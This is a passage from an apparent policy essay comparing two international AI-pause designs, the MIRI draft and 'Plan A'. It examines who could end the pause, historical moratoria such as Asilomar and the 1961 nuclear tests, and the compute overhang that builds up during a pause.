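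The coalition would also control the only legal route to superintelligence. During a strict halt, this would mostly let it stop others, because neither founding government would have a superhuman system to command. Under Plan A, the two governments would have more power, because long before 2040 they would oversee huge numbers of AIs as capable as top human experts. That could strengthen them against their own citizens as well as other states.

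Plan A's public research records offer one protection that the MIRI draft lacks. They would let a scientist in Brazil challenge a decision made in Washington or Beijing, though not vote on it. A coalition could go further by giving members other than the two founders elected seats on the council, paying compensation for wrongful shutdowns and letting its powers expire unless most members renewed them. Each of these changes would make the coalition fairer, but the expiry rule would also let the other members end a pause that both founders still considered necessary.

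A race may be worse than the coalition, since it could leave a single government or company in command of a superintelligence. Two rivals that could veto each other would have trouble using the coalition for conquest, though they could still agree to exploit everyone else.

### A pause that nobody lifts

An AI regulator would tend to be too cautious, because officials lose their reputations if they approve something disastrous, but few people blame them for a cure that was never invented. Companies selling approved models might also prefer a pause that kept new competitors out, and the inspectors' jobs would depend on it.

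A moratorium can end by agreement. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules. They could use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. AI regulators would lack this advantage, because nobody knows how to build a weakened superintelligence that would be both safe to test and similar enough to the real thing.

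When a government would end a pause also depends on how it weighs lower risk against another year's delay in the benefits of advanced AI. In Gan's simulations, the second year of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and the third by less than 5. A government that would accept 10 points of added risk to get the benefits a year earlier would stop after the second year, while one that would accept only 2 would want the third. Governments that agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about when to end the pause.

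The table compares how the two designs would settle this.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When the pause may end | When developers can build superintelligence safely | In the scenario, after five years of safety work with expert-level AI |
| Who decides | Presumably the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto | The United States and China, by bargaining |
| If the two disagree | The halt continues | One may go ahead, and the other must decide whether to punish it |
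| Computing power at the end | As much as the Council has allowed factories to add | About 10,000 times as much as in 2029 |

Neither design has a test that inspectors could apply to tell when the pause can safely end. The MIRI draft leaves the Council to decide what counts as safe. This protects the world from a hasty restart, but it also lets either founder prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, China could refuse to end the pause until it had as many chips as the United States, which would then have to hand over chips, wait or leave the agreement.

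Plan A is less likely to get stuck, because a government that is tired of waiting can test whether its rival would really destroy the data centres. But this favours the bolder government, which can end the pause when it wants if its rival doesn't dare to destroy them.

Negotiators could combine the two by requiring both founders' consent to restart and publishing in advance what evidence would justify it. For example, independent teams might have to show that they can detect and correct dangerous goals that other researchers have deliberately trained into existing models. Such a test would make it harder for a government to approve a restart without evidence, or to keep finding new reasons to refuse one, though passing it would not prove that a superintelligence was safe.

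### Restarting with stored-up computing power

The Soviet Union prepared in secret for months before ending the nuclear test moratorium in September 1961. It then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until the following April to begin a large series above ground. The moratorium had slowed both countries, but the Soviet Union gained an advantage by choosing when to restart.

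An AI pause could end even more abruptly. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold each year, as it did up to mid-2026, it would grow about 119-fold during a five-year pause. A training run that took five months on 100,000 chips in 2026 would then take about 30 hours on the same share of the world's chips. If training methods also became 1.5 times as efficient each year, developers could train models with the equivalent of about 900 times as much computing as before the pause.

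Members could avoid much of this by limiting chip production or switching to inference-only chips. They would have to act early, because owners would resist destroying chips they had already paid for. A limit would preserve the American lead in chips, so China might agree only if it received a larger share of new chips.

The coalition could also lift the pause in steps. If it began at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and doubled the limit every six months, it would take five years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Inspectors could test the new models at each step and halt the increases if they found something dangerous. But a government that broke the rules during those years could use the chips already in its data centres to jump straight to a much larger training run. The coalition would therefore need its strictest inspections after it had agreed to end the pause, when its members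 might be most eager to drop them.
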